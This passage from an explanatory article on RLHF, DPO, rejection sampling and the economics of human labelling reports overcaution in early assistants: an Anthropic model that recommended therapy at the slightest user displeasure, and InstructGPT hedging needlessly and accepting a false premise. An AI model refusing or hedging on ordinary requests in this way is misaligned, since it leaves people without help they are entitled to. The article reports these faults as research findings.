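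Developers need the limit because they use each batch of answers for several updates. OpenAI split its 512 answers into eight groups of 64 and made one update with each. For the first group every ratio is 1, because the policy hasn't changed since it generated the answers. By the eighth group it has changed seven times. Schulman and colleagues compared training with and without a limit across seven simulated robot tasks, scoring an untrained policy 0 and the best result 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82 on average, and the best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping scored 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, because on one task the policy became far worse than an untrained one.

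The clip in RLHF compares the policy with itself a few updates earlier, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an easily computed approximation to a strict limit on each update. A policy can stay within the clip's range at every step and still change a lot over a whole run, which for InstructGPT was 500 steps and 256,000 answers. The KL penalty penalizes this accumulated change because it compares the policy with a reference model that stays the same throughout.

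PPO is demanding to run. Training involves the policy, the reference model, the reward model and usually a value function (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024, *Does RLHF Scale?*). GRPO, a later variant, omits the value function. The policy also has to generate new answers throughout training, which is slow because it produces text one token at a time.

### The best possible policy

PPO approaches its goal in small steps, but a short derivation shows where the goal lies. For a single prompt, the objective is the average, over the policy's answers, of:

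r(x, y) − β × ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Since r is the same as β × ln e^(r/β), the two terms combine into one:

−β × ln[π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β))]

The expression under π looks like a probability distribution over answers, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Let Z(x) be its sum over all possible answers, and divide by it:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes β × ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π\*.

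Suppose the reference model gives two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With β at 1, the first answer keeps its weight of 0.6, while the second has a weight of 0.4 × e ≈ 1.09. Dividing by their sum, Z ≈ 1.69, gives the second answer a probability of about 64%. With β at 0.5, the second answer's weight is 0.4 × e² ≈ 2.96, and its probability rises to about 83%.

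The same formula gives the 88% in the moon example, where the two answers started out equally likely and β was 0.5.

Under this formula, two answers with equal rewards keep the same odds against each other as in the reference model, and an answer that the reference model could never give remains impossible. A small β makes the penalty very weak. At InstructGPT's value of 0.02, a reward one point higher multiplies an answer's odds by e^50, a number with 22 digits, so the theoretical best policy would almost never give the lower-scoring answer. A real training run presumably stops well short of that policy.

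Training a large model directly with the formula is infeasible because Z is a sum over every possible answer. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 127 trillion answers that are three tokens long.

### How DPO follows from the formula

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to make Z disappear. They took the logarithm of the formula and solved it for the reward:

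r(x, y) = β × ln[π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β × ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β × ln Z(x), and it cancels out. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy under training in place of π\*, gives the DPO loss:

loss = −ln σ(β × ln[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β × ln[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

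The two-answer example confirms this. With β at 1, the best policy raised the second answer's probability from 0.4 to 0.644, a log ratio of 0.48, and lowered the first's from 0.6 to 0.356, a log ratio of −0.52. The log ratios differ by 1, the same as the rewards, and σ(1) is again 73%.

DPO treats the log ratio, multiplied by β, as an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function can be written in this form, up to a constant for each prompt that affects neither the preferences nor the best policy. The proof assumes that the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability.

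DPO training resembles SFT, except that each example is a pair of answers. The software computes the probability of both answers under the policy and under the reference model, then adjusts the policy. At the start the two models are the same, so both log ratios are zero, the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Each update raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's, with a weight that shrinks as the prediction improves. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model's text could degenerate. The KL penalty no longer appears as a separate term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the reference model in the loss serves the same purpose.

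DPO's derivation guarantees the same best policy as RLHF only if the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model and reflect how often people prefer each answer. With one label per pair, which is common, the data show a 100% preference for one answer. The loss for that pair then keeps falling, without limit, as the policy favours the preferred answer more strongly, and only other comparisons or stopping training early will limit this.

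The loss also depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. If training halves the chosen answer's probability and cuts the rejected answer's to a quarter of its earlier value, the loss falls even though both answers have become less likely. The lost probability must go to other answers, which labellers may never have seen. Hou and colleagues link lowering probabilities in this way to unpredictable behaviour and abnormal outputs.

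DPO also depends heavily on the model it starts from. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) applied DPO to base models without any SFT and saw only modest gains on school mathematics. The base models often replied with just a number or a phrase, while the preferred answers worked step by step. The DPO loss discourages such a large departure from the reference model. Lowering β helped a little. Using less than 10% of the examples for SFT first improved results by 15% to 20% on mathematical and similar tests, because the reference model then already wrote in roughly the style of the preferred answers.

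### DPO against PPO

The first tests against PPO favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on Stiennon's summary comparisons. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. When people compared the two models' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time.

On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's beat them 26% of the time. PPO did worse even though it had also trained on prompts without labelled answers, which might have been expected to help it on unfamiliar material.

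In a test on film reviews, where the real reward was a sentiment classifier's score, DPO achieved more reward than PPO for the same KL divergence. This remained true even when PPO trained on the classifier's score itself, so errors in a reward model can't explain the result. Both methods have the same best policy in theory, so PPO had probably not come close to it, and the result reflects the difficulty of running PPO as much as the merits of DPO. For dialogue, the team couldn't find any settings at which an existing PPO model beat its own base model, so they used another method as a stand-in for PPO.

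How PPO and DPO compare is less clear with larger models and more careful implementations. Hou and colleagues cite 2024 work by Ivison and colleagues that found significant advantages for PPO. Hou and colleagues attribute DPO's popularity among open-source developers to its simplicity and stability, and to the computing power that PPO requires.

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) argues for DPO on different grounds, that a poorly trained reward model can badly damage the policy. This is true, but DPO fits its implicit reward to the same comparisons, so if labellers consistently preferred longer answers, it will learn that preference too. The developer will then have no separate reward model to examine for the fault.

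### Best-of-n and rejection sampling

A developer can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a request, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. In the two-answer example, the better answer has a probability of 0.4. The chance that it appears at least once in n samples is 1 − 0.6^n, which is 64% for two samples, 87% for four and 98% for eight. Two samples therefore do about as well here as the best policy at β = 1.

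Best-of-n does not change the model's parameters, so it avoids the risk of training failing. It performed well enough that Rafailov and colleagues used the best of 128 answers as a stand-in for PPO on dialogue, where sampling more than 128 brought no further gain. The drawback is that the model must generate n answers for every request instead of one.

Best-of-n is also a good test of a reward model, because it separates the quality of the scores from the difficulties of reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues compared it with PPO on three tests of mathematics and science and one of programming, and found that PPO's gains were considerably smaller. The reward model could pick out better answers from the policy's samples, but training with PPO gave the policy only part of that improvement.

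Rejection sampling moves the selection into training. The model writes several answers to each training prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the chosen answers with the ordinary SFT loss. If fine-tuning worked perfectly in the example, one round with two answers per prompt would raise the probability of the better answer from 40% to 64%, and a second round would raise it to 87%. The finished model needs to write only one answer per request, and the training is as simple as SFT. But the model learns nothing directly from the rejected answers, and if all its answers to a prompt are poor, it will be trained on a poor one.

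In a related experiment, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only the preferred summary from each of Stiennon's pairs. This did not significantly improve on the SFT model, although DPO gained a good deal from the same pairs. The selection was weak because each preferred summary was chosen from only two candidates, written by an earlier model, and it may not have been much better than what the SFT model could already write.

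### Fresh answers and fresh labels

The methods differ most in what they need once the first set of comparisons is complete.

| Method | New answers from the model | Separate reward model | New human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred answers | None | No | None |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | None | No | None |
| Rejection sampling | Several per prompt in each round | Yes | Optional |
| PPO | A new batch at every step | Yes | Optional |
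| Best-of-n | n for every request, in use | Yes | None |

The reward model greatly reduces labelling work because it scores new answers without a labeller. During training, InstructGPT produced 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts, and nobody had to judge any of them. At one minute each, that would have taken more than 4,000 hours. DPO on a fixed dataset can learn only from answers that people have already compared. Developers can run it in rounds, with new answers from the latest model, but someone or something then has to compare those answers.

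Training on new answers without new labels is useful only while the reward model can score those answers accurately. Ziegler and colleagues tested this by training one policy with labels for the original model's answers only. For another, people kept labelling new answers as the policy changed, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. The two policies did about equally well on cheerful or descriptive stories. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels 71% of the time, and the other policy's summaries were often inaccurate. This is probably because a small change of style keeps the policy's answers close to the text used to train the reward model, while learning to summarise moves them much further away.

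Collecting labels during training is inconvenient, because training has to pause whenever the labellers fall behind. Stiennon and colleagues instead alternated between collecting large batches of comparisons and retraining their models. Ouyang and colleagues could also repeat this cycle, but most of their comparisons came from models trained only on demonstrations, and some came from policies trained with PPO.

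## How laboratories combined the stages

OpenAI went through the stages once to train InstructGPT, using demonstrations, then comparisons, then PPO. Other laboratories soon began to repeat the later stages. By 2024 Meta was training Llama 3 in six rounds, each with new human comparisons, and had replaced PPO with rejection sampling and DPO.

### InstructGPT: a single pass

Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts with written answers for SFT, about 33,000 with ranked answers for the reward model, and about 31,000 without human labels for PPO. The same team of about 40 contractors wrote the answers for SFT and ranked those for the reward model.

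Few of the demonstrations answered prompts from real customers. Labellers wrote 89% of the SFT prompts, whereas customers wrote 80% of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for PPO. The labellers also wrote less than the figure of 13,000 suggests. Many of their prompts combined an instruction with worked examples, and the team turned a single instruction into several training examples by varying the worked examples included with it. The answers to labellers' prompts were short, averaging 38 tokens, and half had 18 or fewer.

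OpenAI trained two kinds of SFT model on this data. One went through the demonstrations 16 times and served as a baseline in tests. The other went through them only twice, with 10% pretraining text mixed in, and was the starting point for PPO. The team found that adding the pretraining text helped the PPO stage.

In the main test, labellers compared answers to prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. To give GPT-3 a better chance, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for an opening text that would make it follow instructions. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They preferred it to the SFT baseline 73% of the time, so training on comparisons had added a good deal to what the model learned from demonstrations.

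Labellers even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They were judging how well each model did what customers had asked, and GPT-3 often didn't attempt the task. The small model wasn't more capable in general. On SQuADv2, a test of questions about a passage, it scored 45.5 and GPT-3 scored 64.3.

Two checks support the preference results. A second group of labellers, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The result also held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which should have suited GPT-3 better.

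InstructGPT was more accurate than GPT-3 but far from reliable. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. It also hedged too much. Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what the model knew, and the reward model probably learned to give hedged answers high scores.

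### Lost skills and computing costs

RLHF made the model worse at some standard tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, tested without worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT baseline | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
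| DROP (reasoning about figures in a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The last column shows the repair. During PPO, the team kept training the model to predict text from GPT-3's pretraining data, which adds a term to the objective:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ × average of ln π(pretraining text)

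For each small batch, the software computed one update from the reward and another from pretraining text, multiplied the second by γ = 27.8 and added them. Training used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote. Labellers liked the model's answers about as much as before, and it regained most of the score it had lost on SQuADv2 and translation. It even scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag.

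The repair helped little on DROP when the prompt had no worked examples. With examples, the repaired model scored 33.3 on DROP, compared with 35.3 for GPT-3, and both scored about 70 on SQuADv2. The model had therefore kept most of the skill. Part of the loss may have come from the format of its answers, because both tests measure overlap with a short reference answer, and an assistant that replies in full sentences will score lower.

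Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler solution, a stronger KL penalty, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with GPT-3 as the reference. Even with β at 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, the reward fell sharply and the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover. A likely reason for the incomplete recovery is that the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, while the pretraining text covers much more.

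The team measured computing in petaflop/s-days, each equal to running a machine at 10^15 operations per second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, SFT took 4.9, and PPO with the added pretraining text took 60. SFT used about 0.13% as much computing as pretraining, and PPO used about 1.6%.

Much of the 60 petaflop/s-days used for PPO may have gone on processing the text added for the repair. That text came to about 2 million examples. If each one filled the model's window of roughly 2,000 tokens, processing them all would have taken about 50 petaflop/s-days, at GPT-3's pretraining rate of about 12 petaflop/s-days per billion tokens. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on this kind of training was better value than building a larger model.

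### Anthropic's weekly comparisons

Anthropic, which later released the Claude assistants, left out demonstrations. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) started from a 52-billion-parameter model that they had trained to behave as if its prompt contained sample conversations with a good assistant. They then trained it further using only comparisons and PPO.

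Crowdworkers held conversations with the model and saw two possible replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any task they liked and chose the better reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The work proceeded in three phases:

- With the starting model, they made 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.
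- With best-of-n sampling, usually from 16 candidates, they made another 52,000 and 2,000.
- With policies trained by PPO, they made 22,000 more helpfulness comparisons over about five weeks.

In the last phase, Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly once a week. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its replies, added the results to the earlier data, and then trained a new reward model and policy. They expected this to provide comparisons between two good replies, which the early data lacked. Because PPO can make a policy's replies less varied, they had crowdworkers work with several versions of the policy at once.

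Bai and colleagues then tested whether the newer comparisons helped because they were better or only because they added more data. They trained one policy using the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the first phase and another using a set of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each phase, and kept all other settings the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the crowdworkers may have become more skilled as the project went on, so the fresh replies may not fully explain the preference.

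The harmlessness data had a different problem. An early version of the assistant recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed even slight displeasure. Refusing is an easy way to avoid harm, and the data gave little guidance on anything better. The crowdworkers always continued with the more harmful reply, so the later turns of these conversations never showed a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. The team partly fixed this by using a larger proportion of helpfulness prompts in PPO.

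Bai and colleagues found no general loss of skill in their larger models, although they did not mix in pretraining text. On standard tests, RLHF lowered the small models' scores. It raised the scores of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters when the prompt contained no worked examples, and made no difference when the prompt included them. These results are hard to compare with OpenAI's because HellaSwag was almost the only skill test that both teams used. Crowdworkers also preferred the final assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, but Bai and colleagues caution that this may not reflect performance on real tasks.

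### Llama 2's successive versions

Meta collected comparisons on a much larger scale. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company began with public instruction data but found much of it too poor or too uniform, so it set aside millions of examples and used 27,540 demonstrations from its own annotators instead. It then stopped collecting demonstrations, partly because the model's answers were often as good as the annotators', and shifted its effort to comparisons, eventually collecting 1,418,091.

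An annotator wrote a prompt, saw answers from two versions of the model and chose one. The annotator also graded the preference on a four-step scale, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta built the grade into the reward model's loss by subtracting a margin m:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m)

If the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, adding a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, so training pushes the scores further apart. Clearer preferences had larger margins. The margin improved accuracy on pairs with a clear winner, but Meta dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the data grew.

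Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two aims can conflict. During PPO, it used the safety score as the reward if the prompt looked risky or the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

New comparisons arrived in weekly batches, and Meta used them to train five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Meta used only rejection sampling until V4, then added PPO as a second step. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers for rejection sampling, and the smaller models learned from the selected answers. PPO ran for 200 to 400 steps. Each step took about 330 seconds for the largest model, so its full run took about 18 to 37 hours.

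V3 learned only from answers that V2 had written, and it became worse at some things, such as composing rhyming lines. Meta restarted each version from the base model, so a skill missing from the selected answers could disappear. Meta fixed this by also training on the best answers from all earlier versions.

Meta's own reward models scored the chat model above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. Because these reward models might be biased towards the model they had helped to train, Meta also used GPT-4 as a judge. The final version won more than 60% of those comparisons. Human evaluators saw much less difference in helpfulness. They preferred Llama 2 in 36% of cases, called 31.5% a tie and preferred ChatGPT in the rest. Their prompts included no coding or reasoning.

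### Why comparisons age

*Llama 2* gives a reason for collecting new comparisons before each version. As the model improved, it wrote different kinds of answers, and a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on answers unlike those in its training data. Comparing the latest model's answers kept the reward model accurate on the answers it would score next.

Hedging, a fault of InstructGPT, illustrates how this could happen. Imagine a first model that rarely adds caveats. Labellers tend to prefer its answers when they include one, so the reward model learns that caveats raise the score. Training then produces a policy that puts five caveats in every answer. Labellers would dislike these answers, but the reward model scores them highly because its training data contains no comparison in which an answer with five caveats lost to an answer with one. The earlier judgements are still correct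 for the answers they covered, and a few hundred comparisons of the new policy's answers would supply the missing information.

Laboratories needed each new batch of comparisons to keep up with the policy, but the average comparison carried less information than before, because better replies are harder to tell apart. Bai and colleagues' final reward model, trained on data from all three phases, matched crowdworkers' choices on 74% of test comparisons from the first phase, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. As Llama 2 improved, its annotators placed a growing share of pairs in the lowest grade of preference. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time when the preference was strongest, but only 54.7% of the time in the lowest grade, where guessing would give 50%.

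Old comparisons remain useful alongside new ones. Meta kept about 1.5 million public comparisons, mostly of text that its own models had not written, in the training data for its reward models. It saw no harm from keeping them and thought they might help the reward models generalise. Not every training run needs new comparisons, since OpenAI obtained InstructGPT's large gains mostly with comparisons of answers from SFT models.

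### Six rounds for Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a more settled routine. Its largest model had 405 billion parameters, and each of the six rounds had five steps:

1. Annotators talked with several recent models, compared two answers at each turn and could then edit the better one to improve it further.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, except those in which the two answers were of similar quality.
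3. A recent model, usually the best available, wrote 10 to 30 answers to each of the annotators' prompts, and the reward model picked one.
4. Meta fine-tuned the base model on these answers, together with other model-written data and a small amount of human-curated data.
5. It ran DPO on the result, mainly with the latest comparisons.

For InstructGPT, SFT meant training the model to imitate answers written by people, but by the time of Llama 3 most of the fine-tuning data came from models. Human judgement still affected these answers, because the reward model that selected them was trained on human preferences.

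Meta tried PPO too, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and gave better results, especially at following precise instructions. It left the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a message out of the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so the loss pushed their probability up and down at once, and the model would repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Meta also added an ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2, which helps stop DPO from lowering that answer's probability.

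Steps 2 and 5 used different data because old comparisons are more useful for training a reward model than for DPO. A reward model has to score good and bad answers of many kinds, so old comparisons still help it. DPO changes the policy's probabilities for the answers in its data. If an early model wrote those answers, the current policy may hardly ever produce anything like them, and changing their probabilities will do little good. Meta used recent comparisons for DPO so that the data would resemble what the policy was writing.

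Meta, for Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Anthropic, for its assistant, carried data from one round to the next and trained a new model on it each time. Errors in one model's parameters therefore did not pass directly to the next model, but unwanted patterns in the data could. Data from the early rounds of Llama 3 contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, so Meta wrote rules to remove or rebalance such examples. Meta also made the prompts harder as the model improved. For code, it trained a specialist model so that annotators would have better programs to judge.

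### How much data each assistant used

The figures below are for training data, and come from the four papers.

| Assistant | Demonstrations | Human comparisons | How often developers collected comparisons | Training on comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 12,725 | 33,207 prompts, each with 4 to 9 ranked answers | Mostly once | PPO |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | None | About 162,000 | Three phases, the last with roughly weekly updates | PPO |
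| Llama 2 (2023) | 27,540 | 1,418,091, plus about 1.5 million from public datasets | Weekly batches | Rejection sampling, later with PPO |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Shares by category only | Shares by category only | Six rounds | Rejection sampling and DPO |

InstructGPT's comparison dataset looks smaller than it was because it is counted in ranked sets of answers, while Llama 2's is counted in pairs. OpenAI's labellers ranked about 33,000 sets, which contain up to 1.2 million pairs, so Llama 2's total of 1.4 million may be only slightly larger. But Meta's annotators made each of those 1.4 million choices separately, about 43 times the number of sets that OpenAI's labellers ranked. The number of demonstrations only doubled from InstructGPT to Llama 2.

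*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that general English made up 82% of Llama 3's comparisons but only 53% of its fine-tuning examples. Reasoning and tool use made up 6% of the comparisons and 21% of the fine-tuning examples. The answers that annotators compared averaged 284 tokens, up from 234 for Llama 2, so each judgement involved more reading.

After Meta had collected 1.4 million comparisons, the accuracy of Llama 2's reward models was still rising with each week's data. Meta took this as a sign that more annotation would improve them further.

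## The price and supply of human labels

Two published estimates put the price of a human comparison at $0.67 and $1.30. At those prices, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would have cost between about $950,000 and $1.8 million. Meta probably paid more, because its annotators also wrote the prompts and graded the strength of each preference. Even several times as much would be modest for a company of that size, so it isn't obvious that price kept datasets of human labels small. But both estimates are for crowdworkers making fairly quick choices, and the lawyers, doctors and programmers whom laboratories were hiring by 2026 cost far more.

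### What a label costs

Most of the price of a label is the labeller's time. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid people £9 (about $12) an hour to label short TikTok comments for hate speech. Each label cost 8.3 cents, which allows about 25 seconds per comment. *DOC* (2022) paid workers $1.20 for each comparison of long stories, aiming for $20 an hour. That allows 3.6 minutes per comparison. A story comparison cost 14 times as much as a comment label. The higher wage accounts for less than a factor of two, and the rest is reading and thinking time. Comparing assistants' answers presumably also became more expensive as the answers grew longer.

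The figure of $0.67 comes from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which calculated it from a price list, although Raghavendra and colleagues quote it as a sum the researchers paid. Google Cloud charged about $0.11 per 50 words for classification work, and the average summary comparison contained 304 words. The calculation leaves out the cost of training labellers and any premium for experts.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) also arrived at $1.30, using a different calculation. Ganguli and colleagues reported in 2022 that crowdworkers cost them at least $60,000, and their dataset contains 39,000 to 45,000 samples, depending on the version. This gives $1.30 to $1.55 per sample, and Banerjee and colleagues used the lower figure. The crowdworkers were trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, so this figure is only a rough guide to the price of an ordinary comparison.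 *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports costs of $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison from an actual comparison project, where each comparison took between ten seconds and five minutes.

Writing an answer should cost more than choosing one, but the published prices overlap. Raghavendra and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per written example, taken from a project on test questions for language software. At $20 an hour, a dollar pays for only three minutes of work. A labeller who spent 12 minutes on a careful explanation would cost $4 at the same wage, not including the cost of checking it.

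Checking labels can add a lot to their cost. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers judged whether "they" referred to one person or several, at $41 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay everyone but used only the work of those who met their standard, which raised the cost to $93 per 100 usable examples. More carefully recruited students cost $69 per 100. For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), researchers tried to prevent bad work by training 14 workers, speaking to them daily and reviewing their labels after every 100 to 200. They paid $6,972 for 14,228 labels, or 49 cents each, not counting the time they spent on supervision.

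Another safeguard is to have several people judge the same pair. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives a price of ¥6.3, a little under a dollar, for a comparison with three annotators. If each annotator is right 75% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84% of the time, at three times the price of a single judgement. If all three tend to favour longer answers, the extra judgements do little to correct that bias. A developer could instead spend the same money on three times as many pairs, each judged once.

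Some human comparisons cost almost nothing because they come from votes people have already cast. One public dataset, SHP, consists of preferences inferred from the scores of Reddit comments. Banerjee and colleagues trained three families of models on it, and in every family performance fell below that of the untrained model. Models trained on HelpSteer3, in which annotators compared assistants' answers under explicit guidelines, kept improving as the amount of data increased. One likely reason for the difference is that Reddit scores reflect a comment's visibility, humour and fit with community norms as well as its helpfulness. Another is that SHP's answers are forum comments, so the models also learned to write in the wrong style. Clear instructions to labellers are probably worth their cost, but this comparison doesn't show how much they contribute.

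### The market for experts

As models improved, laboratories needed labellers with specialist training, because a crowdworker who can tell which of two stories is more cheerful may not be able to tell which of two legal arguments is sound. Micro1 recruits programmers, lawyers, doctors, professors and financial analysts to review and correct models' output, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI’s latest 20-something billionaire got his start at L.A. garage sales* (2026).

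Experts in this industry earn up to $100 an hour, according to Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Business Insider. That is about eight times the rate for the TikTok comments. Micro1 pays people $50 to $90 an hour for the less specialised work of annotating videos of robots, its founder told Ámbito in *Ali Ansari y Micro1*.

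A laboratory pays more for an expert's time than the expert receives. Contractors for Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, reportedly get 60% to 70% of what the company bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. At that share, a laboratory pays about $143 to $167 an hour for an expert who earns $100. A 15-minute comparison then costs at least $36, more than 50 times the $0.67 estimate.

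Suppliers of human labels have grown quickly. Micro1's annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $4 million in 2024 to $200 million in February 2026, according to its founder. In September 2026 the head of Snorkel AI said its annualised revenue had passed $350 million, up from roughly $20 million a year earlier, as reported in CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*. Mercor's reached $2 billion in the summer of 2026.

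Annualised figures overstate how much a fast-growing company has earned. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, cites a report by The Information that Mercor's actual revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million. About 91% of it came from companies that build large general-purpose models, so most of Mercor's business depended on a small group of customers.

These revenues also include products and services other than comparisons and demonstrations. Snorkel's experts write tasks and grading rubrics, and the company sells simulated environments, which laboratories use to train reasoning models. Mercor also sells evaluations. The growth is good evidence that laboratories want more expert work, but it doesn't show that they are buying more of the labels used in RLHF.

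The number of available experts is harder to establish. Mercor's chief executive puts the company's network at more than five million experts (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Minfin reported that just over 30,000 contractors were working on Mercor's platform in February 2026. The two figures come from different months and may count different things, but most people in the network are probably not working at any one time. Pay may not be enough to keep all of them. Business Insider interviewed more than 60 labellers, who could earn thousands of dollars a month but often found the work monotonous and chaotic, and sometimes morally draining.

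Laboratories can also lose access to a supplier. Meta, which had bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion in June 2025, suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach there in March 2026.

### Labels compared with computing

For small models, training on a label costs far less than obtaining it. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) measured the computing cost per example for models of up to 8 billion parameters. The cost ranged from $0.00002 for SFT on a 1-billion-parameter model to $0.0003 for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model. A human label at $0.50 to $1.00 costs about 1,700 to 50,000 times as much.

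Wang and colleagues kept computing costs low by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If training cost rises in proportion to the number of parameters, DPO on a model as large as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 would cost about 1.5 cents per comparison, still far less than the label.

Reinforcement learning narrows the gap between labelling and computing costs because the policy has to write new answers throughout training. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days for their larger summarisation model. That would cost about $13,000 at $1.75 an hour, the GPU rental price that Raghavendra and colleagues give for 2025. The 64,832 comparisons would cost about $43,000 at $0.67 each. Processors and prices have changed since 2020, so the comparison is rough, but labelling would cost about three times as much as computing, rather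 than thousands of times as much.

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, found a similar ratio for the industry's leading models, estimating that labelling cost 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. They added up the estimated revenues of major labelling companies, such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and divided the total by the reported computing costs of top models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

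The two totals cover different work. A labelling company's revenue includes sales to all its customers, for any purpose, including models that were never released. The computing total includes only each model's final training run. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that it leaves out earlier research and the cost of building data centres. A fair test would compare what one laboratory spent on labels for a model with everything it spent on computing for that model. Laboratories rarely publish their spending on labels, as Raghavendra and colleagues note, and outsiders usually have to estimate the spending on computing.

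Zhu and Kang's figure for growth is less convincing. They say that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3, and they attribute most of the growth in labelling to Mercor, whose annualised revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million. But they also quote a Bloomberg report that Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024. Adding $99 million from Mercor could not have multiplied a total that large by 88. The factor of 88 may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates.

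They also look at two reasoning models, assuming that a person would charge $100 to produce each training example. The 600 examples for SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, would then cost $60,000, compared with $360 for computing. MiniMax-M1's roughly 140,000 examples would cost $14 million, compared with about $500,000 for computing. Zhu and Kang point out that labels would still cost more than computing at $10 each. At $0.67 each, however, MiniMax-M1's examples would cost only $94,000. That rate is too low for difficult work by experts, but the difference shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumed price.

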